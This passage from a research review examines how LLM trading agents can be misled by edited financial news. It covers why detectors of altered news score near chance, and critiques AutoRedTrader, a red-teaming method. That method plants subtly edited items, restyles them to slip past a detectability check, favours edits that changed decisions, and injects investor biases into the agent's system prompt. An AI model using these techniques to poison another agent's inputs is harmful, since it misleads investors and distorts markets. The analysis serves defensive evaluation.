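Many systems do not take even simple steps such as removing hidden text and normalizing characters. Rizvani and colleagues checked four popular tools for collecting web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, newspaper3k removed only some of it, and none of the four normalized characters by default. Removing everything that the page's code marks as invisible would still miss text in almost the same colour as the background.

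Lee and Park's cleaner deleted the labelled commentary line, which raised GPT-4o's index from −1.88 to 0.08. The index was 0.61 on the unedited input. The cleaned input should have differed from the unedited input only in small details such as missing dollar signs, so the remaining gap may be due to chance or to those details. Limiting the prices the agent could set helped less, raising the index only to −1.60.

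For a trading agent, deleting all commentary would also remove much of the news it needs.

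## Why detectors miss edited news

Text cleaning does not undo changes to a cause, figure or tone. A trader could add a detector, a model that reads each news item and judges whether someone has altered it. Researchers call this task reference-free detection when the model sees only the item itself. Most language models tested on RFC-BENCH, a benchmark for this task, did little better than chance.

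### How the pairs were made and checked

Jiang and colleagues collected the titles and summaries of 1,404 Yahoo Finance articles about 223 stocks, dated from 25 April to 15 December 2025. They describe their 1,826 pairs as coming from 1,826 news sources. For both numbers to be right, at least 422 pairs must reuse an article from another pair, perhaps with an altered figure in one and a replaced cause in the other. An appendix gives 1,845 pairs, but the counts for the four types of edit add up to 1,826.

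A keyword search first sorted the articles by the type of edit that suited them. For example, an article containing "due to" could have its stated cause replaced, while a tone edit needed an article with a financial measure and mild or hedged wording. GPT-4.1 sorted the articles this left unsorted, then rewrote each article under the rules for its type. Software rejected rewrites much longer or shorter than the original. FinBERT checked that tone edits had not turned good news into bad.

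A PhD student who had worked in finance reviewed all the rewrites and corrected or removed the faulty ones. One rewrite left out of the benchmark was about the chipmaker AMD. GPT-4.1 had added a claim that the average selling price of a chip had dropped by more than 30%. Experts then audited 238 rewrites, with a required pass rate of at least 80%, which the tone edits only just reached. The table shows what remained after the two annotators judged the rewrites and the reviewers settled their disagreements.

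| Edit | Rewrites the annotators judged | Kept | Set aside as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | 557 | 532 | 7 |
| Altered figure | 775 | 703 | 20 |
| Shifted tone | 315 | 253 | 53 |
| Replaced cause | 395 | 338 | 43 |
| Total | 2,042 | 1,826 | 123 |

Tone edits make up 14% of the benchmark but 43% of the ambiguous items. Excluding the ambiguous items makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the edits closest to honest reporting, which a detector would still encounter in a real news feed.

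### One item or both versions

Jiang and colleagues asked 14 models two questions. For reference-free detection, they gave the model one item, either original or edited, and asked it to answer "true" or "false". For what they call comparative diagnosis, they gave the model both versions, told it that one was genuine and the other misinformation, and asked which of the four types of edit the misinformation contained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

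| Model | One item, no examples | One item, best result with examples | Both versions, naming the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 53.6% | not reported | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7% | 58.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.0% | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 48.5% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | not reported | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 57.7% | 97.7% |

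Guessing gets half of the single items right, and the best model without examples, DeepSeek-reasoner, got 53.6%. Two or eight labelled examples helped some models, and GPT-4.1 reached 58.4% with two. The paper's introduction gives the best result with examples as 56.7%, which is the larger Llama model's score. The percentages exclude replies that were not a clear "true" or "false", including 1,099 from Llama 3.1-8B when it had no examples.

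The scores in the last column, mostly between 85% and 97%, show how often the models identified the type of edit when they could see both versions and were told which one had been edited. They don't show how often the models would detect an edit without being told. A model that always answered "altered figure" would have scored 39%. A trader who finds two conflicting reports of Brantholm's results has a harder problem, because nobody has labelled one of them genuine.

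Identifying the type of edit does take some understanding of the text. A simple statistical model that used only length, punctuation, numbers and shared words did much worse than the typical language model. Jiang and colleagues give the scores for each type of edit only in a plot, but their examples show which types the models confused. One model labelled the reversal in the Nvidia story an altered figure, although the percentages had not changed. In an Amazon story, the edit turned an analyst's praise into a downgrade and changed the reason to match, and the model labelled it a replaced cause.

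Newer models have results only on this easier question. *Mint-Agent* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 95.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 94.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.3% for Mint-Ag, a smaller model that the team trained for finance. All the paper's scores are consistent with a sample of 300 pairs, which would put Claude two pairs ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues describe the test as identifying misinformation, but they used only comparative diagnosis, so their scores do not show whether a 2026 model would notice an edit in a single item.

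The wording of the single-item question may have lowered some of the older scores. It asked the model to check whether the information was false and to answer "true" or "false", so "true" could mean either that the item was true or that it was false. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini both scored about 45%, which is too far below 50% to be chance over some 3,600 items. Reversing every answer from GPT-5.2 would have given 54.3%, better than any model's published score without examples. The labelled examples made the meaning of "true" clear, and with them GPT-5 Mini rose to 57.7%. Another possible explanation for the scores below 50% is that these models accepted text written by GPT-4.1 more readily than text written by journalists.

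Clearer wording does not solve the problem. In *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Hoang and Nguyen (2026) asked six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, plainly whether each item was true or false. Without examples or extra training, the models scored 49% to 53%.

### Reasons the models gave

One of the models that explained their answers rejected a genuine story that Tesla's 2025 earnings were expected to fall by nearly 30%. Its explanation was that no verified forecast supported the figure. Financial news often includes forecasts that a reader cannot immediately verify, so a detector that applied this standard would reject much of it.

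Another model accepted an edited Reuters story in which McDonald's sales "decisively" beat estimates, and its output included the claim that the company really had reported growth of 3.8%. Jiang and colleagues describe the story's figures as fabricated, but the story reads more like a tone edit, and the rules for tone edits did not allow changes to figures. If the 3.8% is genuine, the model's claim was correct and it missed only the stronger adverbs.

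In a third case, the model correctly rejected an edited story about the Chinese carmaker NIO, but only because it assumed the current year was 2023 and the story was about 2025. It would have rejected the original for the same reason.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept a plausible text unless they have another version to compare it with. That fits the McDonald's case but not the Tesla or NIO cases, in which the models were too suspicious. A simpler explanation for many missed edits is that the text does not contain the information needed to tell whether it was edited.

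### What a text cannot reveal about itself

In an example from Hoang and Nguyen, a genuine news item said that shares in the hotel company Hilton were up 11.2% since its last earnings report, and the edited version changed the figure to 0.6%. Both versions are ordinary sentences about a share price, so someone who does not know the price has no reason to believe one over the other.

Wang and Saxena use reports of a chief executive's arrest to argue that a filter that looks only at content cannot tell an invented report from a genuine early one of the same form. The filter gives one answer for each text, so it must be wrong once if the same words are true on one occasion and false on another. Making the filter stricter does not help, because it would then also block genuine reports.

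Two reports rarely match word for word, but the argument also works with features that are more common in edited items than in genuine ones. If half the items are edited, the highest accuracy that any detector can reach from the text is

best accuracy = 50% + *D*/2

*D* is the largest gap between the percentage of edited items and the percentage of genuine items that have a given feature, or combination of features, that a detector could look for. If the word "remarkable" appears in 12% of edited items and 2% of genuine ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, *D* is ten points. A detector that flags the word catches 12% of the edited items and passes 98% of the genuine ones. Its accuracy is the average of the two, 55%, which equals 50% plus half of *D*. DeepSeek-reasoner's accuracy of 53.6% corresponds to a gap of 7.2 points. If edited news had the same mix of features as genuine news,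 *D* would be zero, and no detector could do better than chance from the text alone.

How much this limits a detector in practice depends on how good the editing is. A detector can catch impossible or inconsistent figures, like those in the edited Nvidia story, without outside information, but a careful editor would not leave them in.

A detector can also flag unusual claims. Few chief executives are arrested in any given week, so a report of an arrest deserves more doubt than a report that Hilton's shares rose. But unusual events tend to move prices most, so a trading agent that ignored them would lose much of the benefit of reading the news. This check would also miss the Hilton edit, because 0.6% is an ordinary figure.

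The argument no longer applies once the detector can use evidence from outside the text, such as the publisher's identity, Hilton's actual share price, another outlet's version of the story or information from the model's training data. All nine open models in RFC-BENCH had come out by the end of April 2025, so most of the benchmark's news could not have been in their training data. A model trained later might recognise the edited Hilton figure as wrong because its training data included the real one. That would raise its benchmark score without helping it judge news published after its training.

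### Trained detectors that score 95%

Some detectors score far higher on RFC-BENCH than one might expect from the argument. In spring 2026, Hoang and Nguyen won a reference-free detection competition based on the benchmark, scoring 95.4% on the public test and 96.3% on the private one. Two other teams came within a percentage point of those scores. Of the remaining two teams, one scored about 75% and the other 55% to 60%. GPT-4.1, given two examples, scored 55% to 57%.

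Hoang and Nguyen fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on labelled items from the benchmark. Model size made almost no difference to the scores. On their own test data, the fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters both scored 96% when their instructions included no examples. It seems unlikely that a model with only 0.5 billion parameters had learned to judge whether a claim about Hilton was plausible.

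The detector may have memorized the other version of the story. Hoang and Nguyen randomly assigned 70% of the items to training. If they assigned items individually rather than in pairs, about 70% of the test items had their other version in the training data. A detector that had learned to accept the original Hilton item could reject a near-copy with a different figure. If it got all of those test items right and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 30%, it would score 85%. The true figure would be somewhat higher because some articles appear in several pairs.

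The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Hoang and Nguyen found that the misclassified items in their own test data had no genuine version in the training set. In a later analysis, the errors in one direction were concentrated on stories the model had not seen in either version. They argue that an edit to a single number leaves no clue in the language, and they do not regard the pattern as a sign of memorization. Their argument is true of the Hilton item, but it applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar stories. If the detector did worse on unfamiliar ones, it was probably using the versions it had seen to classify the others.

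Memory of this kind would not fully explain a score of 96%, so the detectors probably used writing style too. GPT-4.1 wrote all the edited items, and journalists presumably wrote most of the genuine ones. Fine-tuning could teach a model to recognise patterns in GPT-4.1's writing, such as frequent use of certain adverbs. This would make *D* in the formula large, but only against an editor who uses GPT-4.1 in the same way. Someone who changed one figure by hand would leave the journalist's style intact.

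To find out how much the detectors have learned, researchers could keep all versions of a story together in either the training data or the test data, and test the detectors on edits made by people or by a different model. Without such a test, the 96% score measures only how well a detector recognises RFC-BENCH's own edits. The same caution applies to any detector trained and tested on edits from the same source, and may apply to the detector in AutoRedTrader.

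### Benchmarks that supply evidence

Most earlier tests of financial misinformation give the model something to check a claim against. Fin-Fact pairs financial claims with evidence. *FinNLP-FNP-LLMFinLegal-2025 Shared Task*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes a competition in which models had to verify claims and explain their verdicts. FinDVer contains 700 statements based on companies' financial reports, each with the relevant paragraphs from the report. Half agree with the paragraphs and half contradict them.

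In *MFMDQwen*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on FinDVer and RFC-BENCH. The first two models in the table had no extra training for the task. MFMDQwen, their own detector, is a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Model | FinDVer, with evidence | RFC-BENCH, without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 82.1% | 52.9% |
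| MFMDQwen | 70.0% | 95.4% |

The two untrained models did well when they could compare a claim with a company's report and were close to guessing when they could not. The gap of about 29 percentage points is only a rough measure of how much the evidence helped, because the two benchmarks contain different claims and the FinDVer test had only 140 items. The other eight models' published RFC-BENCH scores can't be used in this comparison because they are identical to those for a set of Chinese social media posts, which looks like a copying error.

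MFMDQwen shows the opposite pattern. Its training included 1,805 items from RFC-BENCH and 554 from FinDVer. It improved on RFC-BENCH, but on FinDVer it did worse than the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size, which scored 75.0%, or 80.7% when it reasoned before answering. This fits a detector that had learned to recognise GPT-4.1's edits, because better judgement about financial claims should have helped on both benchmarks.

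How well people would do at reference-free detection is unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest that experts, and often careful non-experts, can notice misleading edits from the wording alone, but they report no human score. Their reviewers had the original beside the edited version and knew which was which. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o does worse than human experts on FinDVer, a test that supplies evidence. A financial analyst who had only the Hilton item and no share price would have to guess, as the models did.

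### Few edited items among many genuine ones

Half the items in RFC-BENCH are edited, but the share in a news feed would probably be far smaller. This matters because when most items have the same answer, a detector can be highly accurate by always giving that answer. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) is a benchmark for bias in how models judge financial claims in different scenarios. In it, 121 of the 144 claims in each of four languages are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 84%. In a feed where one item in a hundred has been edited, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

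Two separate rates give a better picture. Sensitivity is the share of edited items that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of genuine items that it lets through. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. Suppose that a trading agent receives 1,000 items, of which 10 are edited, and that a detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 53.6%. (DeepSeek-reasoner's accuracy would be the same if one rate were higher and the other lower.)

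edited items caught = 10 × 0.536 ≈ 5
genuine items wrongly flagged = 990 × 0.464 ≈ 459

Only about one in 87 flagged items has been edited, hardly better than the one in 100 expected from picking items at random. If the agent discards every flagged item, it loses nearly half of its genuine news, and the share of edited items in the rest falls only from 1% to 0.87%.

The next table repeats the calculation for the best score with examples and for Hoang and Nguyen's winning score, again with equal sensitivity and specificity.

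| Sensitivity and specificity | Edited items caught, of 10 | Genuine items wrongly flagged, of 990 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.6% | 5 | 459 | 1.2% |
| 58.4% | 6 | 412 | 1.4% |
| 96.3% | 10 | 37 | 21% |

Even if the winning detector worked as well on live news as it did in the competition, four out of five of its flags would be wrong. Someone who checks each flag by hand could accept that, since they would find nearly all the edited items in 46 checks. An unsupervised trading agent would lose the 37 genuine items among the 46, which could include the unusual news that matters most to a price.

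Wang and Saxena recommend reporting the attack success rate against a defence at a fixed false-positive rate, so that a filter can't look good merely by blocking a lot of news. In this example, a detector that catches 96.3% of edited items needs a false-positive rate just under 1% for half its flags to be correct.

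## AutoRedTrader, a test that adapts its edits to the agent's decisions

Someone who edits news can use a detector too, keeping only the edited items that pass it. Liu and colleagues do this in AutoRedTrader, an automated test of trading agents. The test is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses so that its owner can fix them. AutoRedTrader edits genuine news, adds the edited items to the pool that an agent reads from, and records which of the agent's decisions change. It then uses more of the types of edit that came before a changed decision.

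### From a genuine item to a planted one

A language model first makes a subtle edit to each genuine item, such as replacing a cause or altering a figure. A similarity evaluator then compares the edited item with the original, and a detectability evaluator judges how likely a detector would be to flag it as misinformation. The edited item has to meet two constraints:

similarity to the original ≥ similarity threshold
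detectability ≤ detectability threshold

An unedited item would probably meet both constraints. They only limit how far an edit can go, while the instructions for each type of edit make the item misleading.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, with thresholds of 0.8 for similarity and 0.5 for detectability. In the Brantholm item, the model replaces "strong demand from water utilities" with "favourable exchange rates". The edited item scores 0.9 for similarity, which is high enough, but 0.6 for detectability, which is too high. AutoRedTrader therefore rewrites it, either as formal academic prose or in the style of a BBC news report, with instructions to keep the content. If detectability drops to 0.4, the item goes into the pool. If not, AutoRedTrader starts again with a new edit, up to a set number of attempts per item.

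The printed algorithm does not measure similarity again after the rewriting. A change of style usually alters more words than the edit did, so the rewritten Brantholm item might score only 0.7 and still enter the pool. The algorithm also seems to rewrite items whichever constraint they failed, although Liu and colleagues describe rewriting as a remedy for detectability alone. An edit that changed the original too much could therefore enter the pool once it passed the detectability evaluator. Some of the planted items may be less subtle than the constraints suggest, but it is hard to know how many because Liu and colleagues publish neither the thresholds nor any similarity scores.

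Liu and colleagues' appendix also contains instructions for a kind of rewriting that their method does not list. It keeps the facts but makes an item look more authoritative by adding credibility cues (a formal tone and vague references to analysts or market participants). If they used this rewriting in their test, some changed decisions may be due to these cues rather than the listed edits.

### What "hard to detect" means here

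Liu and colleagues count an item as hard to detect if it passes their own evaluator. They do not name the model behind the evaluator or report how many genuine items it would flag. Both details matter because, on RFC-BENCH, models without extra training performed close to chance, while detectors trained on GPT-4.1's edits caught most of them.

Liu and colleagues say that a small change to a number or a cause often leaves traces in the wording, and that rewriting removes them. But changing only a number leaves no such trace, as the Hilton example showed. The traces more likely come from the language model that made the edit, which tends to rephrase the surrounding text. If so, rewriting hides that model's style but would not get a changed figure past a check against the company's accounts.

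Five of AutoRedTrader's twelve authors also worked on RFC-BENCH with Jiang and colleagues, and four helped to build InvestorBench, which supplied the agent. Closely connected teams therefore designed the edits, the detection problem and the agent. This overlap does not make the results wrong, but a detector from another team would give a more independent test of how hard the edits are to detect.

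### Favouring the edits that worked

Liu and colleagues state the attacker's aim as an optimization problem. The attacker chooses a probability for each possible manipulation to maximize the average of Δ, which measures how much a manipulation changes the agent's decision. In the simplest case, Δ is 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because there are endless ways to edit a text and the agent's memory keeps changing during the test.

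AutoRedTrader uses a simple count instead. For each type of edit, *h* is the number of times that type has led to a changed decision so far. The chance of choosing it next is

weight = 1 + α*h*
probability = weight / sum of all the weights

The 1 gives every type some chance, including those that have never worked. The number α sets how strongly past success counts. Liu and colleagues do not give its value, so the example below uses 0.5. It also uses only three types of edit.

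| Type of edit | Changed decisions so far (*h*) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced cause | 4 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Altered figure | 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Shifted tone | 0 | 1.0 | 18% |

If replacing the cause changes another decision, the weight of that kind of edit rises to 3.5 and its probability of being chosen rises to 58%. AutoRedTrader chooses the rewriting style in the same way.

The rule comes from the Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, so a colour that comes up early becomes more likely to come up again. Over many draws the mix of colours settles, but where it settles depends heavily on the first few draws. AutoRedTrader could likewise end up using one type of edit more often because of early luck.

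The count also doesn't account for how often AutoRedTrader has tried each type. Suppose it has used a replaced cause eight times and an altered figure four times, and each changed the decision a quarter of the time. The counts are 2 and 1, and the weights are 2.0 and 1.5, so the replaced cause gets more weight even though the two work equally well. Dividing each count by the number of attempts would fix this.

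An agent reads several items before each decision, so it is also unclear which edit should get the credit. If three of the items are planted, perhaps only one affected the decision. Liu and colleagues update the counts from the two decisions and the list of retrieved items, but they do not explain how they divide the credit. If every planted item on the list gets some, the rule will favour edits that the agent often retrieves, whether or not they affect its decisions.

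### Access that a news writer would not have

AutoRedTrader also manipulates the agent itself. For some items, it chooses one of five biases that researchers have studied in human investors: overconfidence, loss aversion, herding (following the crowd), anchoring (sticking too closely to an initial figure) and confirmation bias (preferring evidence for what one already believes). It then uses the agent's system prompt to tell the agent to reason with that bias. It becomes more likely to choose overconfidence if the portfolio is worth more than at the start, and loss aversion if it is worth less.

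Someone who can only publish news could not do this. Liu and colleagues allow for the problem with a third constraint, which limits the attacker to changing the parts of the agent's input they can reach. But the paper assumes that these parts include the system prompt. An attacker who can edit the system prompt would hardly need to edit the news, because they could use the prompt to instruct the agent what to buy.

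The feedback also requires inside access. To update its counts, AutoRedTrader needs the agent's decisions, the items it retrieved and the decisions it would have made without the attack. The agent's owner can get all of this by running the agent with and without the attack, but an outsider sees at most the trades. AutoRedTrader is therefore better suited to helping owners test their agents than to estimating what an outsider could do. Outsiders could practise on a similar agent of their own, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether edits chosen for one agent would also mislead another.

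The algorithm chooses a bias for each news item, but the agent has only one system prompt when it makes a decision. Liu and colleagues also do not explain what the prompt contains when the agent retrieves five items with different biases.

### The Bitcoin test

Liu and colleagues tested the InvestorBench agent on Bitcoin over 60 consecutive days, from 1 March to 29 April 2023. They added misleading items to the news pool every day.

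Bitcoin is an odd choice for these edits because most of the published editing instructions involve company figures, such as revenue, profit margins and earnings per share, or mix-ups between a parent company and its subsidiary. Edits might work better on shares, because company news contains more details to change, or worse, because the agent would also have company reports to rely on. Liu and colleagues also present AutoRedTrader as a test for stock prediction, in which the agent forecasts whether a price will rise or fall, but they give no results for that task.

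The AutoRedTrader test may include days the agent had already seen. Before a test, an InvestorBench agent goes through a warm-up period in which it sees how the price changed from each day to the next and stores what it learns in memory. For cryptocurrencies, Li and colleagues ran the warm-up from 11 February to 4 April 2023, which includes 35 of the 60 days in the AutoRedTrader test. Liu and colleagues do not describe their own warm-up. If they kept the original dates, the agent had seen how prices moved on those 35 days before it traded them, and the test would probably make it look more profitable and harder to mislead than it is.

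### The attacks used for comparison

Liu and colleagues compared AutoRedTrader with three other ways of producing misleading news. None was made for finance, so they asked each for misleading versions of the same genuine news. *Pliny* is a public collection of prompts for getting language models past their safety rules. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a general tool for testing the safety of language models. The tool combines known attack methods and records which combinations have worked.

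The last of the three is LIFE. Liu and colleagues describe it as a method for generating fake news, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, present it as a detector. LIFE instructs a language model to reconstruct an article as fake news and records the probability that the model gives to each word actually in the article. It works from the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Their average over an article of *N* words is

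average = −(1/*N*) × Σ log(probability of each word)

The average negative log probability is 0.69 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 if every word has a probability of 0.25. Fake articles tend to have lower averages than real ones because the model gives their words higher probabilities. LIFE picks out the ten sentences that matter most to a first judgement of the article, and a second model classifies the article from the word probabilities in those sentences. Its accuracy was between 89% and 94% on three sets of articles, mainly about politics and celebrities.

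Wang and colleagues had language models write fake articles as test material, and Liu and colleagues may have adapted that step. Either way, the result Liu and colleagues report for LIFE comes from their own adaptation and is not a measure of how well LIFE detects fake news. LIFE might have served as AutoRedTrader's detectability evaluator, though perhaps not a good one. Changing one figure in a genuine article leaves nearly all the other words unchanged, so the probabilities would hardly change.

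### Results

The table gives the results for each attack. The last five rows show ablations, in which Liu and colleagues removed one component of AutoRedTrader at a time. Each run had 60 decisions, so the numbers of changed decisions follow from the published percentages.

| Run | Exposure rate | Changed decisions, of 60 | Attack success rate | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | none | none | none | +23.50% |
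| LIFE | 73.00% | 9 | 15.00% | +39.86% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 10 | 16.67% | +52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 13 | 21.67% | +44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69.00% | 16 | 26.67% | +22.27% |
| Without the similarity and detectability tests | 63.00% | 11 | 18.33% | +34.61% |
| Without feedback | 64.00% | 13 | 21.67% | +40.13% |
| Without bias | 63.33% | 14 | 23.33% | +39.36% |
| Without subtle edits | 58.33% | 13 | 21.67% | +38.21% |
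| Without rewriting | 66.00% | 11 | 18.33% | +21.64% |

AutoRedTrader changed more decisions than any other attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that misleading news written for finance works better than general-purpose attacks, and that every component of AutoRedTrader contributes to its success. The numbers support both claims but are too small to establish either.

### How much of the agent's reading was planted

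Every exposure rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of items out of 300, so the agent probably retrieved five items a day. With AutoRedTrader, 207 of the 300 items were planted, or three to four out of every five.

This is more than one would expect if the agent retrieved planted and genuine items equally often. The algorithm makes at most one edited version of each genuine item, so after a single pass through the news, planted items would make up at most half the pool and the exposure rate would be 50% or less. Edited versions of the same story may have accumulated during the test, or the editing may have made items more similar to the agent's trading question. Liu and colleagues do not report the size of the pool.

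An outsider would struggle to supply two thirds of what an agent reads. This large share also makes it less certain why an agent changed its decision. The planted items replaced genuine ones, leaving only one or two genuine items on an average day, so the agent may sometimes have decided differently because it had lost useful news, not because the planted items misled it. Replacing the same genuine items with harmless text could separate the two effects.

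LIFE had the highest exposure rate and changed the fewest decisions. Liu and colleagues infer that retrieving an item is not enough to change a decision, and that AutoRedTrader's items were also more relevant to the decision. However, the agent read about 24 planted items per changed decision with LIFE, 13 with AutoRedTrader, 11 with Pliny and 10 with AutoRedTeamer. By this measure, AutoRedTrader's items were no more persuasive than AutoRedTeamer's, and AutoRedTrader changed more decisions because the agent retrieved more of its items. The measure is crude, since a fourth misleading item on the same day may add little to the effect of the first three.

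### A lead of three decisions

AutoRedTrader changed 16 decisions and AutoRedTeamer changed 13. With only 60 decisions, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 17% to 39% and 13% to 34%, respectively. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because these intervals are calculated as if the days were independent, but the agent remembers earlier days.

Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is better. If two attacks were equally effective, each day on which only one of them changed the decision would be like a coin toss. The comparison favors AutoRedTrader most if it changed the same 13 decisions as AutoRedTeamer plus three more. But three tosses all come out the same way one time in four, too often to rule out luck. Even a lead of five decisions would arise by chance about 6% of the time in the best case. By the usual 5% standard,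 the results are not enough to conclude that AutoRedTrader beats AutoRedTeamer or any of its own ablated versions. Its leads of six decisions over Pliny and seven over LIFE could meet the standard, but only if the attacks mostly changed decisions on the same days.

The comparison with AutoRedTeamer may favor AutoRedTrader. Liu and colleagues' description suggests that the other attacks could only supply news, while AutoRedTrader could also change the agent's instructions. The version of AutoRedTrader without bias is closest to what a news writer could do, although it still learns from the agent's decisions. It changed 14 decisions, one more than AutoRedTeamer.

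Detecting a difference as small as 26.67% versus 21.67% fairly reliably would take about 1,150 decisions for each attack, by the standard formula for comparing two separate samples. That is more than three years of daily Bitcoin trading. Repeating the same 60 days would help only partly, because repeated runs measure the randomness in a model's answers but do not add independent market histories, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out. A convincing test would need several runs and several assets or periods.

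### No second clean run

Liu and colleagues mention no repeated runs and did not make a second clean run to measure the noise. They also do not report the language model or temperature they used, so readers cannot estimate the noise from the settings. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reported the median of five runs when they tested the same kind of agent.

Other experiments suggest that the noise could be anywhere from zero to larger than the whole effect. Wang and Saxena repeated 150 decisions without an attack, and none of them changed, but their agent had no memory and ran at a temperature of only 0.1. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found much more variation at 0.6, the temperature that InvestorBench used. When the same scenario was repeated three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. Those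 agents also chose which asset to trade, so their decisions could differ in more ways than buy, sell or hold.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 450 pairs of simulated runs that started from the same prompt. All 24 daily decisions matched in only 19.8% of the pairs. The two runs in a pair used different rules for carrying out orders, but that explains only part of the variation, because 61% of the pairs that diverged already differed at the first response, before the rules could have had any effect. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) notes that one early difference can change later decisions, and an agent with memory, like the one Liu and colleagues used, seems especially prone to this.

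The AutoRedTrader results give a rough upper limit on the number of random changes. Such changes should have occurred in every attacked run, and the run with LIFE had only nine changed decisions. If all nine were random, about seven of AutoRedTrader's 16 changed decisions would not be explained by chance.

An attack's success rate also varies when the test is repeated. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) repeated 31 attack tests on multi-agent trading systems, using the same 50 combinations of asset and day each time, and found a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points between repeats. This implies that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, which is larger than AutoRedTrader's five-point lead over AutoRedTeamer.

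### How much the edits themselves contributed

The most informative ablation removed the subtle edits. AutoRedTrader could then only restyle genuine news, under instructions to keep all the information, but the agent still changed 13 decisions, compared with 16 under the full attack. The subtle edits may therefore account for as few as three changed decisions. The rest could come from the biased system prompt, the change of style, the loss of genuine news or chance.

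The edits could still matter more than this suggests, because they may have changed decisions on different days from the other components. Removing fewer components would make the overlap easier to see. Liu and colleagues could have tested the edits more directly by keeping the agent's instructions unchanged and comparing edited items with genuine items restyled in the same way. They could also have run the agent with a biased prompt and only genuine news to measure the prompt's effect by itself.

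Every ablated version changed fewer decisions than the full attack, which suggests that each component helps. However, all five comparisons use the same full run, so if that run happened to produce a few extra changes, every component would look useful. The five reductions also add up to 18 decisions, more than the 16 that the full attack changed, so they cannot be separate contributions.

The ablation that removes the tests and the one that removes rewriting may be almost the same experiment, and both versions changed 11 decisions. In the printed algorithm, AutoRedTrader rewrites an item only after it fails the similarity or detectability test, so removing the tests should also remove the rewriting, unless Liu and colleagues changed the procedure for that run. The agent never receives the detectability score, so it is not obvious why passing the test should make an item more persuasive.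 A simpler explanation is that the news-like or academic style influenced the agent.

Liu and colleagues report only the total number of changed decisions for all 60 days. A breakdown by date would help show whether the feedback improves the attack. If AutoRedTrader learns which edits work, it should change more decisions in the second month than in the first. It may not have had time to learn much, because it had 16 changed decisions to learn from and eight types of edit to choose between (the seven named types and a category for everything else).

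### Returns that mostly went up

AutoRedTrader reduced the agent's cumulative return from 23.50% to 22.27%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that returns depend heavily on individual trades, but still treat the fall as supporting evidence that the attack harms the agent. This evidence is very weak because the return is a sum of daily gains and losses. Switching one decision from buy to sell on a day when Bitcoin rose 0.6% would lower the return by 1.2 points, nearly the whole difference.

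In this test, the number of changed decisions was almost useless for predicting whether the agent gained or lost. The agent earned more in seven of the nine attacked runs than in the clean run. With Pliny, ten changed decisions raised the return by 29 points. The version of AutoRedTrader without rewriting reduced the return slightly more than the full attack did, although it changed five fewer decisions.

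The choice of language model can change returns by far more than 1.23 points. When Li and colleagues tested clean agents on Bitcoin from April to November 2023, returns ranged from a loss of 20.8% with Palmyra-Fin-70B to a gain of 34.1% with o1-preview. Buying and holding Bitcoin would have gained 21.8%. Liu and colleagues' simulation also leaves out trading costs, which would reduce the return of any run in which the agent traded more often.

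AutoRedTrader counts any changed decision as a success, including one that makes money, so it does not favour edits that cause losses. Someone manipulating a market would want to push the agent in a chosen direction, such as making it buy an asset that the manipulator is about to sell. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 changes were towards buying and how many towards selling.

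## How a changed decision carries into later trades and returns

If an edited news story causes an agent to miss a purchase on Monday, the agent starts Tuesday without the shares. It may then place a different order than it would have if it had read the original story, even if all of Tuesday's news is genuine. One subtle edit can therefore change several decisions, and the profit or loss depends on how prices move between them.

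### Memory, position and cash

A misleading item can affect later decisions through the agent's memory, the position it holds and the cash it has left.

An edited item can stay in FinMem's memory for almost three weeks. If it attributes Brantholm's growth to exchange rates, the agent may give less weight to a genuine report of strong orders a week later, because its memory already contains another explanation. There is some evidence from outside trading that models misapply stored material. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* describes tests of seven leading models in which stored biases, such as impatience, affected tool use on tasks where those biases were irrelevant.

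The agent can keep its original goal of maximizing its return while acting on a false belief or trading from an unwanted position. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that recent models in a simulated stock-trading environment mostly stuck to their goals under adversarial pressure, although this robustness was brittle.

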